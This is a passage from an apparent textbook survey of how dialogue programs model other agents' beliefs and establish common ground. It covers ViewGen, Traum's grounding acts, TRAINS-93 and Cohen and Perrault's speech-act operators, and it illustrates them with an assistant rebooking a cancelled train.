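To compare its own beliefs with Ana's, the assistant has to store hers. It can keep a separate set of beliefs for each point of view: what it believes, what it thinks Ana believes, what it thinks she thinks it believes, and so on. The Toronto systems of Cohen, Perrault and Allen worked roughly like this, with the inner sets filled in beforehand. Wilks and Bien found this implausible, and suggested asking yourself whether you already know what Reagan thinks Begin thinks of Gaddafi. If you have to work it out, a program should probably do the same, and only when a conversation calls for it.

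### Stores and the default rule

Their system therefore keeps a single row of stores, one for each thing it knows about, such as Frank, the user, coal or Germany. Each store is a loose collection of facts. A line divides each agent's store, as in Frank's record, with the agent's own beliefs above it. The store for coal has nothing above the line, because coal has no beliefs. The program can therefore work out Jim's view of a topic such as the oil crisis, but it can't assign views to the topic itself.

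When the user says that Frank is coming tomorrow, the system files the remark under both Frank and the user. It doesn't try to list everything Frank believes. If he believes the Earth is flat, the system records this because it is odd, but it needs no entry for a belief that the Earth is round, since it assumes educated people believe this.

The same economy lies behind the central rule of the design, *default ascription*: assume that another agent's view of something is the same as your own unless you have explicit evidence that it isn't. To work out what the user thinks of Frank, the program applies the rule by "pushing down" one store into another:

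1. It puts a copy of its store on Frank inside its store on the user.
2. It looks above the line in the user's store for beliefs that mention Frank, and moves them into the copy.
3. If an incoming belief contradicts something in the copy, the incoming belief replaces it.
4. Everything else in the copy stays.

Suppose the system believes that Frank dislikes the user, but that the user thinks Frank likes him. In the copy, the user's belief replaces the system's. If the user also believes that Frank dislikes the system, the system adds that belief, because nothing in the copy contradicts it. If the system knows that Frank is an alcoholic and has no record of the user's opinion, that fact stays in the copy, and the system assumes the user knows it too.

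The program can then push its store on itself into the result, which gives what the user thinks Frank thinks of the system. This innermost store contains Frank's dislike, which leads to the suggestion that the system should leave. When the user asks directly whether Frank dislikes the system, the program omits the user's store and pushes its store on itself straight into Frank's. The resulting store doesn't contain the dislike, so the system replies that it doesn't know.

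The program finds relevant beliefs by looking for Frank's name, which Wilks and Bien admit is far too naive. If the user has an opinion about "John's father", and John's father is Frank, the program will miss that opinion.

### Percolation

Once the program has its answer, it takes the nested stores apart, but any belief that entered the copy without contradicting anything remains in the permanent store. Wilks and Bien call this *percolation*. After the conversation about Frank, the system's own store on him contains the belief that he dislikes the system, with no record that this was only the user's opinion.

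They defend percolation mainly because it saves the program from repeating the same computation. They also cite experiments on the "sleeper effect" as evidence that people come to hold beliefs without direct support. Beliefs that replaced something in the copy do not percolate, because otherwise a program could reverse its opinion of Reagan just by working out what Begin thought of him.

This may be a fair description of how people absorb gossip, but it causes a problem in Wilks and Bien's own example. The system can truthfully say that it doesn't know whether Frank dislikes it only because percolation waits until the conversation is over. If the user asked again the next day, the program would find the entry and answer that he does. Similarly, if Ana believes that the 9:00 has a buffet car and the assistant has no information about this, the assistant would adopt her belief once it had worked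 out her view of the train, and might repeat it to another traveller. Wilks and Bien allow that experiments might lead them to restrict percolation to certain topics, especially attitudes. An assistant would be safer recording the source of each belief.

### ViewGen and its exceptions

Wilks and Hartley's *Belief Ascription and Model Generative Reasoning* describes ViewGen, a program that grew out of this design. Afzal Ballim, who developed it with Wilks, wrote two versions in the programming language Prolog. In one example, the program acts as a medical diagnostician. It believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, while John believes that he is healthy. To work out John's view of himself, the program tries to copy both of its beliefs into his viewpoint. It copies the belief about his height, but John's belief that he is healthy blocks it from copying "not healthy".

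The program also has to recognise conflicts that are not outright contradictions. A belief that someone is healthy should block a belief that they are sick, and a belief that Frank's eyes are blue should block a belief that they are green.

People can also disagree about how many things there are. Suppose the program stores the beliefs that Frank has green eyes and that Jim's father, a different man, has blue eyes, but Mary thinks that Frank *is* Jim's father. Her viewpoint then needs one man instead of two. ViewGen creates him by copying its information about Frank and adding any properties of Jim's father that don't conflict with it, so he keeps Frank's green eyes. If the program started from Jim's father instead, Mary's man would have blue eyes. Wilks and Hartley think people are more likely to make a definite guess like this than to settle for "blue or green". The reverse could easily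 happen with Ana, who might think that the 9:00 and "the Leeds express" were two trains, and plan to take the express if the 9:00 didn't run.

Default ascription goes wrong for what Wilks and Hartley call *atypical* beliefs: expert knowledge, secrets, and what people know about themselves. You know how many fillings you have, but you wouldn't assume that anyone else does, except perhaps your dentist. Wilks and Bien had already noticed the problem. Under their rule, the system would assume that Frank knows everything it knows about itself, and an expert on elephants would assume that the average person knows as much about them.

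ViewGen's solution is to store an atypical belief as an expression that only some believers can evaluate. For tuberculosis, it looks like this:

```
((λx (Cure-for x)) tuberculosis)
```

The part beginning with λ is a function that takes a disease and returns its cure. Anyone can hold the trivially true belief that the cure for tuberculosis is whatever this expression stands for, but only a qualified believer, such as a physician, can evaluate the expression to get a drug. The program can therefore copy the unevaluated expression into a layperson's viewpoint without implying that the layperson knows which drug to take.

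### The train case with stores

Suppose the notice about the 9:00 also offers refunds. The table shows how the assistant works out Ana's view of the train, starting from a store that already records that she expects the train to run.

| The assistant's own belief | Ana's store before ascription | Ana's view after ascription | Is this what she believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 9:00 goes to Leeds. | No entry | The 9:00 goes to Leeds. | Yes |
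| The 9:00 will not run. | The 9:00 will run. | The 9:00 will run. | Yes |
| The operator is refunding tickets for the 9:00. | No entry | The operator is refunding tickets for the 9:00. | No |

The last row is an error. Nothing in Ana's store conflicts with the refund, so the program assumes she knows about it and does not tell her. It also represents her as expecting to catch a train even though she knows the operator is refunding the tickets. A rule that operators refund only cancelled trains would expose the conflict, but someone would have to write it.

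A worse error is possible in the middle row, which is correct only because Ana's store already contains "The 9:00 will run". Neither she nor the assistant said this when they settled on the train, because both assumed it. ViewGen stores other agents' beliefs only where they differ from its own and generates the rest on demand, so there was nothing to store until the notice arrived and their beliefs about the train differed. If the assistant only changes its own belief, the next default ascription will copy the cancellation into Ana's viewpoint, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she knows about it. To prevent this, the assistant has to write her old belief into her store before it changes its own.

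What Ana knows about her train depends on what she has seen or heard, so a record of that is a much better guide than a list of expert topics. Under the exception for expert knowledge, the assistant could assume that only readers of operators' notices know what is in them. This would fix the refund case, but if Ana had read the notice, the assistant would wrongly assume that she didn't know its contents.

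### Three ways to mark what is shared

Default ascription fills in Ana's beliefs, but it doesn't show which of them the assistant shares. A program could compute this by comparing her beliefs with the assistant's. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, propose that people do something similar. A speaker, on their theory, keeps separate representations of self and partner and continuously compares them, which yields both similarities and differences. They argue that a record of mutual knowledge alone isn't enough, because people also need to track what only their partner knows. For instance, Ana's question about the platform makes sense only if she thinks the assistant may know something that she doesn't.

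But matching beliefs may not be shared, as the crossed warnings about the cancellation showed. The program would also have to compare more deeply nested beliefs, and the Roxy stories show that such comparisons can go on forever.

Keeping a flag takes far fewer resources. Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a "one-bit" model by Galati and Brennan, in which a speaker might record only whether they have discussed a topic with this particular partner before. In experiments where two people repeatedly refer to the same abstract shape, their descriptions get shorter. With a new partner, the speaker's descriptions get longer again, although not as long as they were at first. One bit per partner and topic could account for the extra length, since the speaker needs to know only that the partner is new to the shape. It wouldn't explain why descriptions get shorter in the first place, or why speakers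 tend to describe the shape to the new partner in the same terms, for example as a woman climbing. Other researchers replace the bit with a probability that an item is shared.

A flag for "I have told Ana about the cancellation" would stop the assistant from sending the same warning repeatedly. But flags attached to the assistant's own beliefs can't record that Ana still believes the 9:00 is running after the assistant has stopped believing it.

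Airenti, Bara and Colombetti (1993), in *Conversation and Behavior Games in the Pragmatics of Dialogue*, instead treat shared belief as a *primitive*, a basic kind of mental state that one doesn't build out of ordinary beliefs. In their model, an agent has a space for the beliefs it thinks it shares with each partner, and others for those it shares with a group or with everyone. A might share with B the fact that they both like Mozart, with all ecologists the view that nobody should hunt whales, and with all human beings the knowledge that animals die. One axiom connects these spaces to ordinary belief. With SH for "shares", and otherwise in the notation used so far, it is:

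```
(SH x y p) = (BEL x (p ∧ (SH y x p)))
```

Under the axiom, x takes p to be shared with y exactly when x believes p and believes that y takes p to be shared with x. The axiom is circular, like Harman's definition of mutual knowledge, but it covers only x's beliefs, so x can be wrong about y. If the assistant stores (SH s a r), meaning that it takes "the 9:00 will run" to be shared with Ana, it can apply the axiom repeatedly to derive as many levels of nested belief as it needs. Like Clark and Marshall, Airenti and colleagues doubt that people work through an infinite list of such beliefs.

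When the notice arrives, the assistant can replace this entry with (BEL s (SH a s r)), which records that Ana still believes the matter is shared. A flag on the assistant's own beliefs can't express this, and separate stores would need an entry for every level of nesting.

Airenti and colleagues define the intention to communicate in the same circular way. A speaker who communicates p intends the partner to share both p and the fact that the speaker intends to communicate p. They use a circular definition because Grice's account allows a speaker to have a hidden motive. However many nested intentions a definition requires, the speaker might be concealing the next one, in which case the exchange isn't fully open.

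The shared space also contains familiar patterns of interaction, which a hearer uses to work out what a speaker wants. If a guest sitting in your office says "I would like something to drink", you recognise that you are the host and should offer something. If a stranger walked in, said the same thing and waited, you would understand the words but not what you were supposed to do, because the two of you don't share that pattern. How partners acknowledge what they hear determines when an agent may add something to the shared space, and the axiom doesn't specify this.

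### Three levels in the Map Task

A program can easily extend a shared belief to any depth of nesting as long as all the levels agree. It needs separate entries when the levels differ, for example after one partner glances at a newspaper without the other noticing. Taylor and Carletta argue that in cooperative dialogue a program needs separate entries at only three levels.

They worked this out with a simulation of the Map Task, an experiment in which two people have maps of the same imaginary terrain. One of them, the instruction giver, has a map with a route on it and describes the route to the other, the instruction follower. Some landmarks appear on only one map, or have different names on the two. In the simulation, each participant is a program that represents:

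- what is on the maps, as far as it knows;
- what its partner thinks is on the maps;
- what its partner thinks it thinks is on the maps.

Its own beliefs count as the first level, so this is only two levels of *nesting*. The train case needs the same three levels.

To answer a question about a deeper level, the program goes back two levels at a time until it reaches a stored one. It therefore treats what Ana thinks the assistant thinks she thinks as the same as what she thinks, and the next level as the same as what she thinks the assistant thinks. Levels two apart always describe the same person's beliefs, so the program never substitutes one partner's view for the other's.

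Two levels would be too few for the Map Task. Suppose the giver says that a section of the route passes between the palm beach and the swamp, and the follower can't find the swamp. The giver explains that it is to the left of the waterfall. The follower can now place the section, but the giver doesn't yet know this. A follower with only two levels would infer from its own state that the giver already knew. With a third level, it can represent that the giver doesn't know, and it tells the giver that this section is finished.

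Taylor and Carletta argue that cooperative partners don't need a fourth level because they can clear up doubts more simply. In their example, a follower who accepted a landmark and later has doubts can say that she isn't sure she has that swamp after all. A giver who suspects a mistake can ask where the follower thinks the palm beach is. At the next level, the follower has no doubt herself but worries that the giver doubts whether she has the right palm beach. She could say "I'm not sure you believe I have that palm beach", but it would be much more natural to say "I do have that palm beach". Stating her own belief restores the mutual belief directly, and she needn't work out which level has gone wrong.

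Secrecy removes this option. Taylor and Carletta imagine that Ann works for Ford and knows of a secret prototype of the Escort that does 50 miles per gallon. She can still say that the latest Escort does 40, because she is confident that Bob will think of the car in the showrooms. Suppose instead that Bob is an industrial spy who has seen the prototype and found out that Ann works on it, and that Ann has watched his break-in on a hidden camera. She knows that he knows that she knows about the new car, but he doesn't know that she has found him out. A three-level model can't separate this from the deeper levels, so it treats "the new Escort" as ambiguous and Ann asks Bob which car he means, which is sensible for a cooperative partner. If Ann and Bob were trying to hide what they knew, both would keep using the phrase for the showroom car while watching each other for signs of doubt, and they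 would need the deeper levels to do so.

Not every simplification is deception of this kind. A physics teacher who presents Newtonian mechanics without mentioning relativity privately believes something different from the lesson, but can admit this if a pupil asks. Three levels of nested belief are enough to model this case.

Taylor and Carletta ran their simulation with fewer and with more levels but give no success rates, so the case for three levels rests on the argument alone. The argument is good as long as plain statements reach the listener. In the coordinated attack problem, where messages can be lost, the generals are also cooperative, but further messages never give them common knowledge. If they used Taylor and Carletta's rule, both would treat the plan as mutually known once three messages had arrived, and they would attack. This is a mistake by the puzzle's strict standard, but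 stopping there is reasonable for an assistant confirming a change of train.

### How people use what a speaker knows

Psychologists have asked whether human listeners keep the speaker's knowledge apart from their own while working out what a phrase refers to. In Keysar, Barr and colleagues' (2000) *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, a participant and a "director", who was secretly working with the experimenters, sat on opposite sides of a grid with 16 slots, and the director asked the participant to move objects around it. Some slots had a barrier on the director's side, so only the participant could see inside. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the larger two. When the director asked for "the small candle", the participant should have ignored the smallest one, which the director couldn't see.

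Twenty people took part in the first experiment, each with 12 arrangements of objects. In half of these, the hidden slot held something that fitted the director's description, such as the smallest candle, and in the other half it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. Participants looked at the hidden slot for an average of 420 milliseconds when it held a match, compared with 178 milliseconds when it held an irrelevant object. A hidden match also raised their median time to settle on the right object from 2,067 to 2,767 milliseconds. They reached for the hidden object in 23 per cent of the trials with a hidden match, and usually picked it up and moved it, but they never reached for the irrelevant object.

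The participants may have forgotten what the director could see, so in the second experiment 40 new participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves. They still reached for the hidden match in 20 per cent of trials. Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes start from their own point of view and use mutual knowledge to correct the result. They also found that participants looked more at the shared objects just before an instruction, which is compatible with mutual knowledge having some early influence too.

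The smallest candle fitted the director's words better than the candle the director meant, so this was a severe test. *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) used a hidden object identical to the intended one. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the object that both people knew about. In the second experiment, an experimenter gave the speaker a wrong name for one of the objects, and the speaker repeated it. Listeners could identify some objects early only by relying on the speaker's false belief about what was there, and their eye movements showed that they did. The assistant is in a similar position when Ana mentions a train that won't run.

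Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, found an early effect without misinforming anyone. Listeners saw, for example, a large and a small toy duck and a large and a small box, with the large box hidden from the speaker. The speaker could see two sizes of duck but only one box, so the word "small" was already a good clue that the speaker meant a duck. Listeners looked at the small duck sooner than they did when the speaker could see both boxes.

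Eye movements may also make listeners seem more self-centred than they are. You might glance at a hidden candle just because you heard the word "candle", without thinking that the speaker means it. Sikos, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *What do you know?*, therefore measured the brain's electrical response, which has a recognisable pattern when a phrase could refer to more than one thing. Participants heard instructions such as "Click on the brontosaurus with the boots" while looking at four animals, one of which the speaker couldn't see. A second brontosaurus, with a purse, produced the pattern if both people could see it, but not if only the listener could. Distraction could thus explain many of the extra looks in the candle experiments, but it explains less convincingly why people picked up the hidden candle and moved it.

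Most of these experiments concern something the listener knows and the speaker doesn't. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, returned to the harder case of incompatible beliefs. In their task, the speaker studied a display of objects or symbols in different sizes, prepared a description such as "the large A" and looked away. One item then changed into something else, and the listener saw the change before hearing the description. Depending on the display, the word "large" was enough to identify the item from the speaker's point of view, from the listener's, from both or from neither.

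Listeners identified the item early only when "large" was enough to pick it out from both points of view. When the points of view conflicted, they responded more slowly, and in the first of the two experiments they were slower even than when both points of view required them to wait for the noun. If they had given some weight to each point of view, their speed in the conflicting cases should have fallen between the other two. Listeners in the earlier experiment by Hanna and colleagues had managed to use the speaker's false belief. Barr and colleagues used a different task, so their result doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong, but it suggests that people find it hard to use a conflicting belief quickly.

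None of these experiments directly tests Taylor and Carletta's claim, because the listener needs only the first two levels, namely what is there and what the speaker thinks is there. A program with separate belief stores need not copy the mistakes people make under time pressure, but it should expect its partner to make them. Suppose Ana has a second meeting in Leeds, at four o'clock, which she has never mentioned to the assistant. If the assistant writes that "the meeting" has moved, she may briefly think of the later one, even though she could work out that the assistant doesn't know about it. The assistant can avoid this by writing "your noon meeting".

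## How something said becomes shared

Suppose the assistant writes to Ana that the operator has cancelled the 9:00, and asks whether it should book her on the 8:40 from Northgate, a station across town. A program shouldn't yet record that they both know about the cancellation and have a new plan, because Ana may not have read the message or may have misread it. Even if she has understood it, she hasn't agreed to take the earlier train.

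Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, imagine Ann telling Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might be distracted and miss it, or mishear it as "She's sleeping". He might think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. If Ann and Bob each add their own version to what they take to be shared, they will disagree about their common ground without knowing it, and later remarks may make their versions diverge further.

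Many theories of conversation assumed that the hearer understands what is said. On Stalnaker's account, for example, an assertion adds its content to the common ground unless somebody rejects it. Most language-understanding programs made the same assumption. In *Towards a Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, Traum (1991) explains that this worked because the programs either answered single questions from a database or read stories, so they never had to sort out a misunderstanding. When people planned rail shipments together, by contrast, about half of their utterances served to keep the conversation on track and added nothing to the plan.

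### Presenting something and showing that one has understood

In one of the British conversations that Clark and Schaefer studied, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", so he repeats the question, and the partner says "oh" and then "only Friday and Monday". The man succeeded in asking his question only on the second attempt. The partner's answer is better evidence of understanding than the "oh". If the partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", both would have discovered a misunderstanding that "oh" alone would not have revealed.

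Clark and Schaefer call the whole unit a *contribution* and divide it into two phases. The speaker presents an utterance to the partner, who then gives evidence of having understood it. *Grounding* is the process by which the speaker and partner establish that the partner has understood well enough for the utterance to count as shared. Clark and Schaefer call the second phase "acceptance", which is confusing because the partner can show understanding without agreeing. Traum calls evidence of understanding *acknowledgement* and keeps *acceptance* for agreement, which is clearer.

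Understanding is never perfect, so the partners need a standard for when to stop working on it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define this standard as the mutual belief that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People ringing directory enquiries need every digit right, whereas a listener to gossip can miss a name. Demanding more than this would waste both partners' time, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined work.

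Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. In reply to the message about the 8:40, Ana might give any of these:

1. *Continued attention*: on a video call, she keeps looking at the screen and doesn't seem puzzled.
2. *A relevant next contribution*: she asks whether the 8:40 has a buffet car.
3. *Acknowledgement*: she says "mm" or "uh-huh".
4. *Demonstration*: she says "So I'd have to leave home by eight."
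5. *Display*: she repeats "8:40, Northgate."

In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum objects that demonstration is usually stronger than display. This seems right, since Ana could repeat "8:40, Northgate" while thinking of an evening train, but she could hardly work out when to leave home without noticing that the train was in the morning.

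The evidence that someone has understood also depends on the medium. In the British recordings, people who had asked a question followed the answer with something like "m" 36 per cent of the time face to face and 50 per cent on the telephone, perhaps because the other person can't see a nod on the telephone.

If every utterance needs evidence of understanding, and that evidence is itself an utterance, the partners seem unable ever to finish acknowledging each other. Clark and Schaefer reply that each piece of evidence needs only weaker evidence in return. For example, one speaker gives a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much" and moves on. Traum answers that the required evidence must eventually shrink to nothing, and that it would be simpler to say some utterances, such as a plain "uh-huh", need no acknowledgement.

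### Heard, understood, accepted, acted on

Clark and Schaefer distinguish between a hearer who didn't notice an utterance, one who noticed it but didn't catch the words, one who heard the words, and one who understood what the speaker meant. An assistant that makes arrangements also has to know whether its partner has accepted a proposal and whether anyone has acted on it. The stage that the 8:40 reaches depends on how Ana replies.

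| Ana's reply | Heard? | Understood? | Accepted? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | Unknown | No | Try to reach her another way |
| "Can you send my slides to Leeds?" | Unknown | Unknown | No | Raise the train again |
| "Mm" | Yes | She implies so | No | Ask whether to book |
| "Then I'll need the taxi at eight" | Yes | Yes, and she shows it | Very probably | Book, after checking if the ticket is expensive |
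| "Fine, book it" | Yes | She implies so | Yes | Book, then report |

None of these replies moves the proposal to *acted on*. After "fine, book it", Ana and the assistant have agreed on the 8:40, but she has no seat yet, and the train may sell out before the assistant finishes booking. If the assistant told her colleagues in Leeds now that she had a ticket, it would be mistaking the agreement for a completed booking.

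Ana's "mm" does add to the common ground. She and the assistant can now take it for granted that the assistant has *proposed* the 8:40, though not that she will take it. In the same message, the assistant told her that the 9:00 was cancelled, and "mm" may be enough to make that shared too, since she has little reason to doubt it. An assistant that recorded the 8:40 booking as agreed would have created *false common ground*, which means treating something as shared or agreed when the partner never accepted it.

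Even "okay" may not express agreement. Traum (1994), in *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, analyses a recording in which one person, the manager, plans a rail shipment with another who plays a computer system. The manager sets out the last few steps, ending with "move it on to Bath", and the system says "okay". The manager then asks "how does that sound?" The system only then works out that the shipment will arrive at 7 a.m. and says that this is "no problem". Traum treats the "okay" as only an acknowledgement and the later reply as the acceptance. The manager would have had little reason to ask if the "okay" had already expressed agreement.

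Silence is weaker evidence than any of these words. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan discusses Don, who has emailed Michael about meeting at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't reply, Don may telephone, depending on how much time is left. Likewise, the assistant should follow up sooner if Ana's train leaves in the morning than if it leaves next week.

A change of topic is harder to interpret, because moving on is normally a sign of understanding. In another British recording, someone mentions a boy and a listener asks "what's his name then Charlie". The speaker carries on describing other people without answering. Clark and Schaefer conclude that only a *relevant* next contribution counts as evidence of understanding. Traum points out that the next contribution might be just as relevant if its speaker had never noticed the previous one. Ana's request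 about her slides would make as much sense if she hadn't read the message, but her request for a taxi at eight would not. In the planning conversations, the new speaker began with something unrelated to the previous turn in only 2 to 5 per cent of speaker changes, so an assistant has some reason to suspect that a partner who suddenly changes the subject has missed something.

### Traum's grounding acts

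A program can't use the two phases directly, because it has to decide what to do before it has the rest of the conversation. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". These form one presentation if the partner says "ok" only at the end, but two if the partner also says "ok" after the first sentence. The program can't determine which case applies when it receives the first sentence.

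Traum therefore replaced the phases with acts that a single utterance can perform, and with the *discourse unit*, the stretch of talk that the partners ground together. In this example, the assistant opens a unit by proposing the 8:40. The last column shows how each act affects the assistant's record, including its agent model of Ana.

| Grounding act | Example | What the assistant records |
|---|---|---|
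| Initiate | The assistant proposes the 8:40 | Ana takes it to be proposing the 8:40, but this isn't mutually believed yet |
| Continue | It adds that the ticket is refundable | The same for the refund |
| Acknowledge | Ana says "mm" | They mutually believe that it made the proposal |
| Repair | It writes "Sorry, I meant the 8:45" | The new time replaces the old one in what she takes it to mean |
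| Request repair | She asks "From where?" | It owes her a clarification |
| Request acknowledgement | It asks "Did you get that?" | She owes it an acknowledgement |
| Cancel | It writes "Ignore that, the train is full" | The proposal can no longer become shared through this unit |

If Ana opens the unit, the assistant first records what it thinks she is trying to make shared. It can then move this into mutual belief by acknowledging what she said.

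The program keeps track of each unit with a *finite-state machine*, a list of states and the acts that lead from one to another. Besides a state for a unit that nobody has opened, there are six:

| State | Acts that change it |
|---|---|
| 1. Waiting for Ana to acknowledge | She acknowledges: grounded. She requests a repair: state 2. She corrects the assistant: state 3. |
| 2. Waiting for the assistant's repair | It repairs: state 1. |
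| 3. Waiting for the assistant to acknowledge her correction | It acknowledges: grounded. It corrects her in turn: state 1. It requests a repair: state 4. |
| 4. Waiting for Ana's repair | She repairs: state 3. |
| Grounded | Either of them can reopen the unit for a while with a repair or a request. |
| Cancelled | None; the assistant would have to raise the matter in a new unit. |

The table omits a few less common transitions, and the assistant can also cancel the unit from any of the four waiting states. If Ana asks "From where?", the unit moves from state 1 to state 2. When the assistant answers "Northgate", the unit returns to state 1, and Ana's "right" then grounds it. The program can therefore track whether the content is shared and, if not, who has to do what. It can also detect a problem when its partner seems to perform an act that the current state doesn't allow. Either the program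 has misinterpreted the act, or it and its partner disagree about the state.

The machine is too simple to handle some cases. Ana's "From where?" suggests that she has understood the rest of the message, including the news about the 9:00, but the machine treats the entire unit as ungrounded. Traum suggests splitting such a unit in two, so that the part she has understood becomes shared and the rest stays ungrounded until it is repaired. The machine also can't account for people sometimes acknowledging the same thing twice. In the planning conversation, the system corrects a name to "engine E1", the manager repeats "E1", and the system still adds "okay". The unit was already grounded, so the "okay" makes sense only if grounding comes in degrees, which Traum left for later work.

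### Private, proposed and shared

Traum's TRAINS-93 planned shipments on a small imaginary railway with its user. Its dialogue manager, the part that decides what to say next, was designed to keep material in separate stores according to how far it has got. If the assistant worked the same way, the 8:40 would pass through four of them:

1. The assistant has found the train but hasn't mentioned it.
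2. It has proposed the train, and Ana hasn't acknowledged the proposal.
3. They mutually believe that it has proposed the train.
4. Ana has accepted, so the 8:40 is part of their shared plan, which both of them intend to carry out.

When a user told TRAINS-93 that they had better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by eight, the system interpreted the sentence as both information and a suggested goal. It first decided to acknowledge them, which moved them into the store of the user's proposals. It then considered whether to accept them. The system is designed to reject a proposal that won't help or is worse than one it already has. Here it accepted, and used a single "okay" to express both the acknowledgment and the acceptance.

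The design also has the system ask for acceptance when a user acknowledges a proposal without accepting it, as the assistant should after Ana's "mm". But TRAINS-93 interprets "okay", "right" and "good" as accepting whatever the other party has proposed and nobody has yet accepted. It would therefore have missed the difference between acknowledging and accepting that made the human manager ask "how does that sound?" Keeping separate stores is of little use when the program moves things between them because of such ambiguous words.

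### Why a reply is owed

On the Toronto group's account, a successful request makes the hearer want to do what the speaker wants. This explains why a cooperative hearer complies, but not why a hearer who is unwilling or unable to comply still replies. If Ana asks the assistant for a seat on a full train, the assistant can't do what she wants, but it would be odd for it not to answer.

Traum explains such replies with *discourse obligations*, which are obligations to say something. They come from conversational conventions, not from anyone's desires. A question obliges the hearer to answer, and a request obliges the hearer to accept or reject it. Accepting a request or making a promise creates a further obligation to do what was requested or promised. Obligations can't be reduced to goals or intentions, because an agent can be obliged to do something it doesn't want to do, and can decide not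 to do it.

A suggestion calls only for an acknowledgement, but a request calls for an answer. If the assistant writes "You could take the 8:40", Ana can just reply "mm". If it asks "Shall I book the 8:40?", she still has to answer after saying "mm". An assistant that needs a decision should therefore ask for one.

TRAINS-93 deals with obligations first. It then waits for its turn, says what it already intends to say, grounds what the user has said, and considers proposals, before pursuing its own larger goals. Suppose a user says "There are oranges at Corning. Is a boxcar there?" The system interprets the first sentence partly as a suggestion to use those oranges. It checks for a boxcar and replies "No there isn't", which answers the question and acknowledges both sentences. The user and the system now mutually believe that the user has proposed using the oranges, but the system hasn't accepted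 the proposal yet.

Traum concedes that a strict order is too rigid, since some goals should come before some obligations. Under a strict order, the assistant might answer a question about lunch before mentioning that Ana's train wasn't running. One remedy is to make the warning an obligation too. Traum allows for this in the railway system, which can have an obligation to tell its user when a plan goes wrong during execution.

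### Words and silences that mislead

Traum describes an experiment with a telephone system for leaving messages, in which a person typed in what callers said and read them the system's replies. One of the system's requests for a repair sounded too much like a confirmation. A caller thought she had left her message and went on to the next one, while the system was still waiting for her to start again. In Traum's terms, she treated the unit as grounded, but the system treated it as awaiting a repair. The finite-state machine wouldn't necessarily have detected this mismatch, because a speaker may open a new unit at any time.

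An acknowledgement can also be sincere but mistaken. Ana may say "mm" to the 8:40 without noticing that it leaves from Northgate, and her reply won't show that she missed this. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, someone asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the surveyor does. The questioner then explains that they meant who decides the price. They discovered the misunderstanding only because the partner had to give an answer. The assistant could likewise ask what time Ana wants a taxi to Northgate, which she can't sensibly answer without noticing the station.

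A polite reply isn't always an acceptance. "Good, thanks for checking" may express gratitude for the news and leave the booking undecided, although TRAINS-93's rule for "good" would treat it as acceptance. A speaker can also acknowledge an objection with a mild "well" without accepting it, as the system does in another of Traum's recordings. In these cases the partner hasn't agreed, so the assistant has to ask. Politeness can also hide a preference. Ana might say "fine, book it" to avoid seeming difficult, when she would much rather travel the night before. She has still accepted the proposal. Traum keeps proposals separate from beliefs partly to allow for insincere utterances, so an assistant built this way could book the seat and still record that she may not be happy with it.

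Stalnaker's rule would let a remark take effect by tacit consent if nobody objects, and people do rely on something like it when a colleague lets a minor point pass. Clark and Brennan object that if we looked only for signs of trouble, we would often accept things with little justification. Their objection concerns understanding, but it applies more strongly to agreement, because someone can understand a proposal and still be undecided about it.

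Silence can count as consent if the partners have agreed that it will. If Ana had told the assistant last week to book the next suitable train whenever one was cancelled, it wouldn't need a reply before booking the 8:40, because she had accepted the arrangement in advance. It would still need a reply afterwards, because her silence gives it no reason to think she knows to go to Northgate.

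## Dialogue systems that reason from intentions and joint plans

An assistant has booked the 8:40 but doubts whether Ana knows to go to Northgate. It has to decide what to say to her and, when she replies, work out why she said what she did. The Toronto group's programs planned what to say as they would any other action, and inferred a partner's goal from what the partner said.

### Utterances as operators

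On Grice's view of meaning, which Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts*, take up, someone who says "My toe is turning blue" tells you to get off it only if you realise that this is why they said it. To let a program plan such utterances, the group borrowed the *operator* from robot planning. An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, give simplified operators for two speech acts. With x as the speaker and y as the hearer, they are:

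```
REQUEST(x, y, act)
  preconditions: (BEL x "y can do act")
                 (BEL x (BEL y "y can do act"))
                 (BEL x "x wants to make the request")
  effect:        (BEL y (BEL x "x wants y to do act"))

INFORM(x, y, p)
  preconditions: (BEL x p)
                 (BEL x "x wants to inform y")
  effect:        (BEL y (BEL x p))
```

The effects do not include everything the speaker wants to achieve. Once x has informed y that p, y knows that x believes p but may not believe it. In a separate step, CONVINCE, y comes to believe p, and in another, DECIDE, y comes to want to do what x requested. Separating these steps allows for a partner who understands without agreeing. But Perrault and colleagues admit that their version of the steps is trivial, since y becomes convinced simply by learning that x believes p. An assistant built this way would assume that Ana believed every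 message she had read.

The program OSCAR plans by working backwards from a goal. Suppose its goal is to enter a room with a closed door and the user inside. Someone has to open the door. The user could do it but must first want to, so OSCAR plans a request. If it believes that the user doesn't know where the key is, it also plans to say that the key is in the closet. If it believes that the user already knows, it leaves this out.

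A question is a request to be told something, and it makes sense only if the other person knows the answer. OSCAR therefore has to represent that someone knows a thing without knowing the thing itself. For Ana's train, the difference is between these two formulas:

```
(BEL a ∃x "the train leaves from platform x")
∃x (BEL a "the train leaves from platform x")
```

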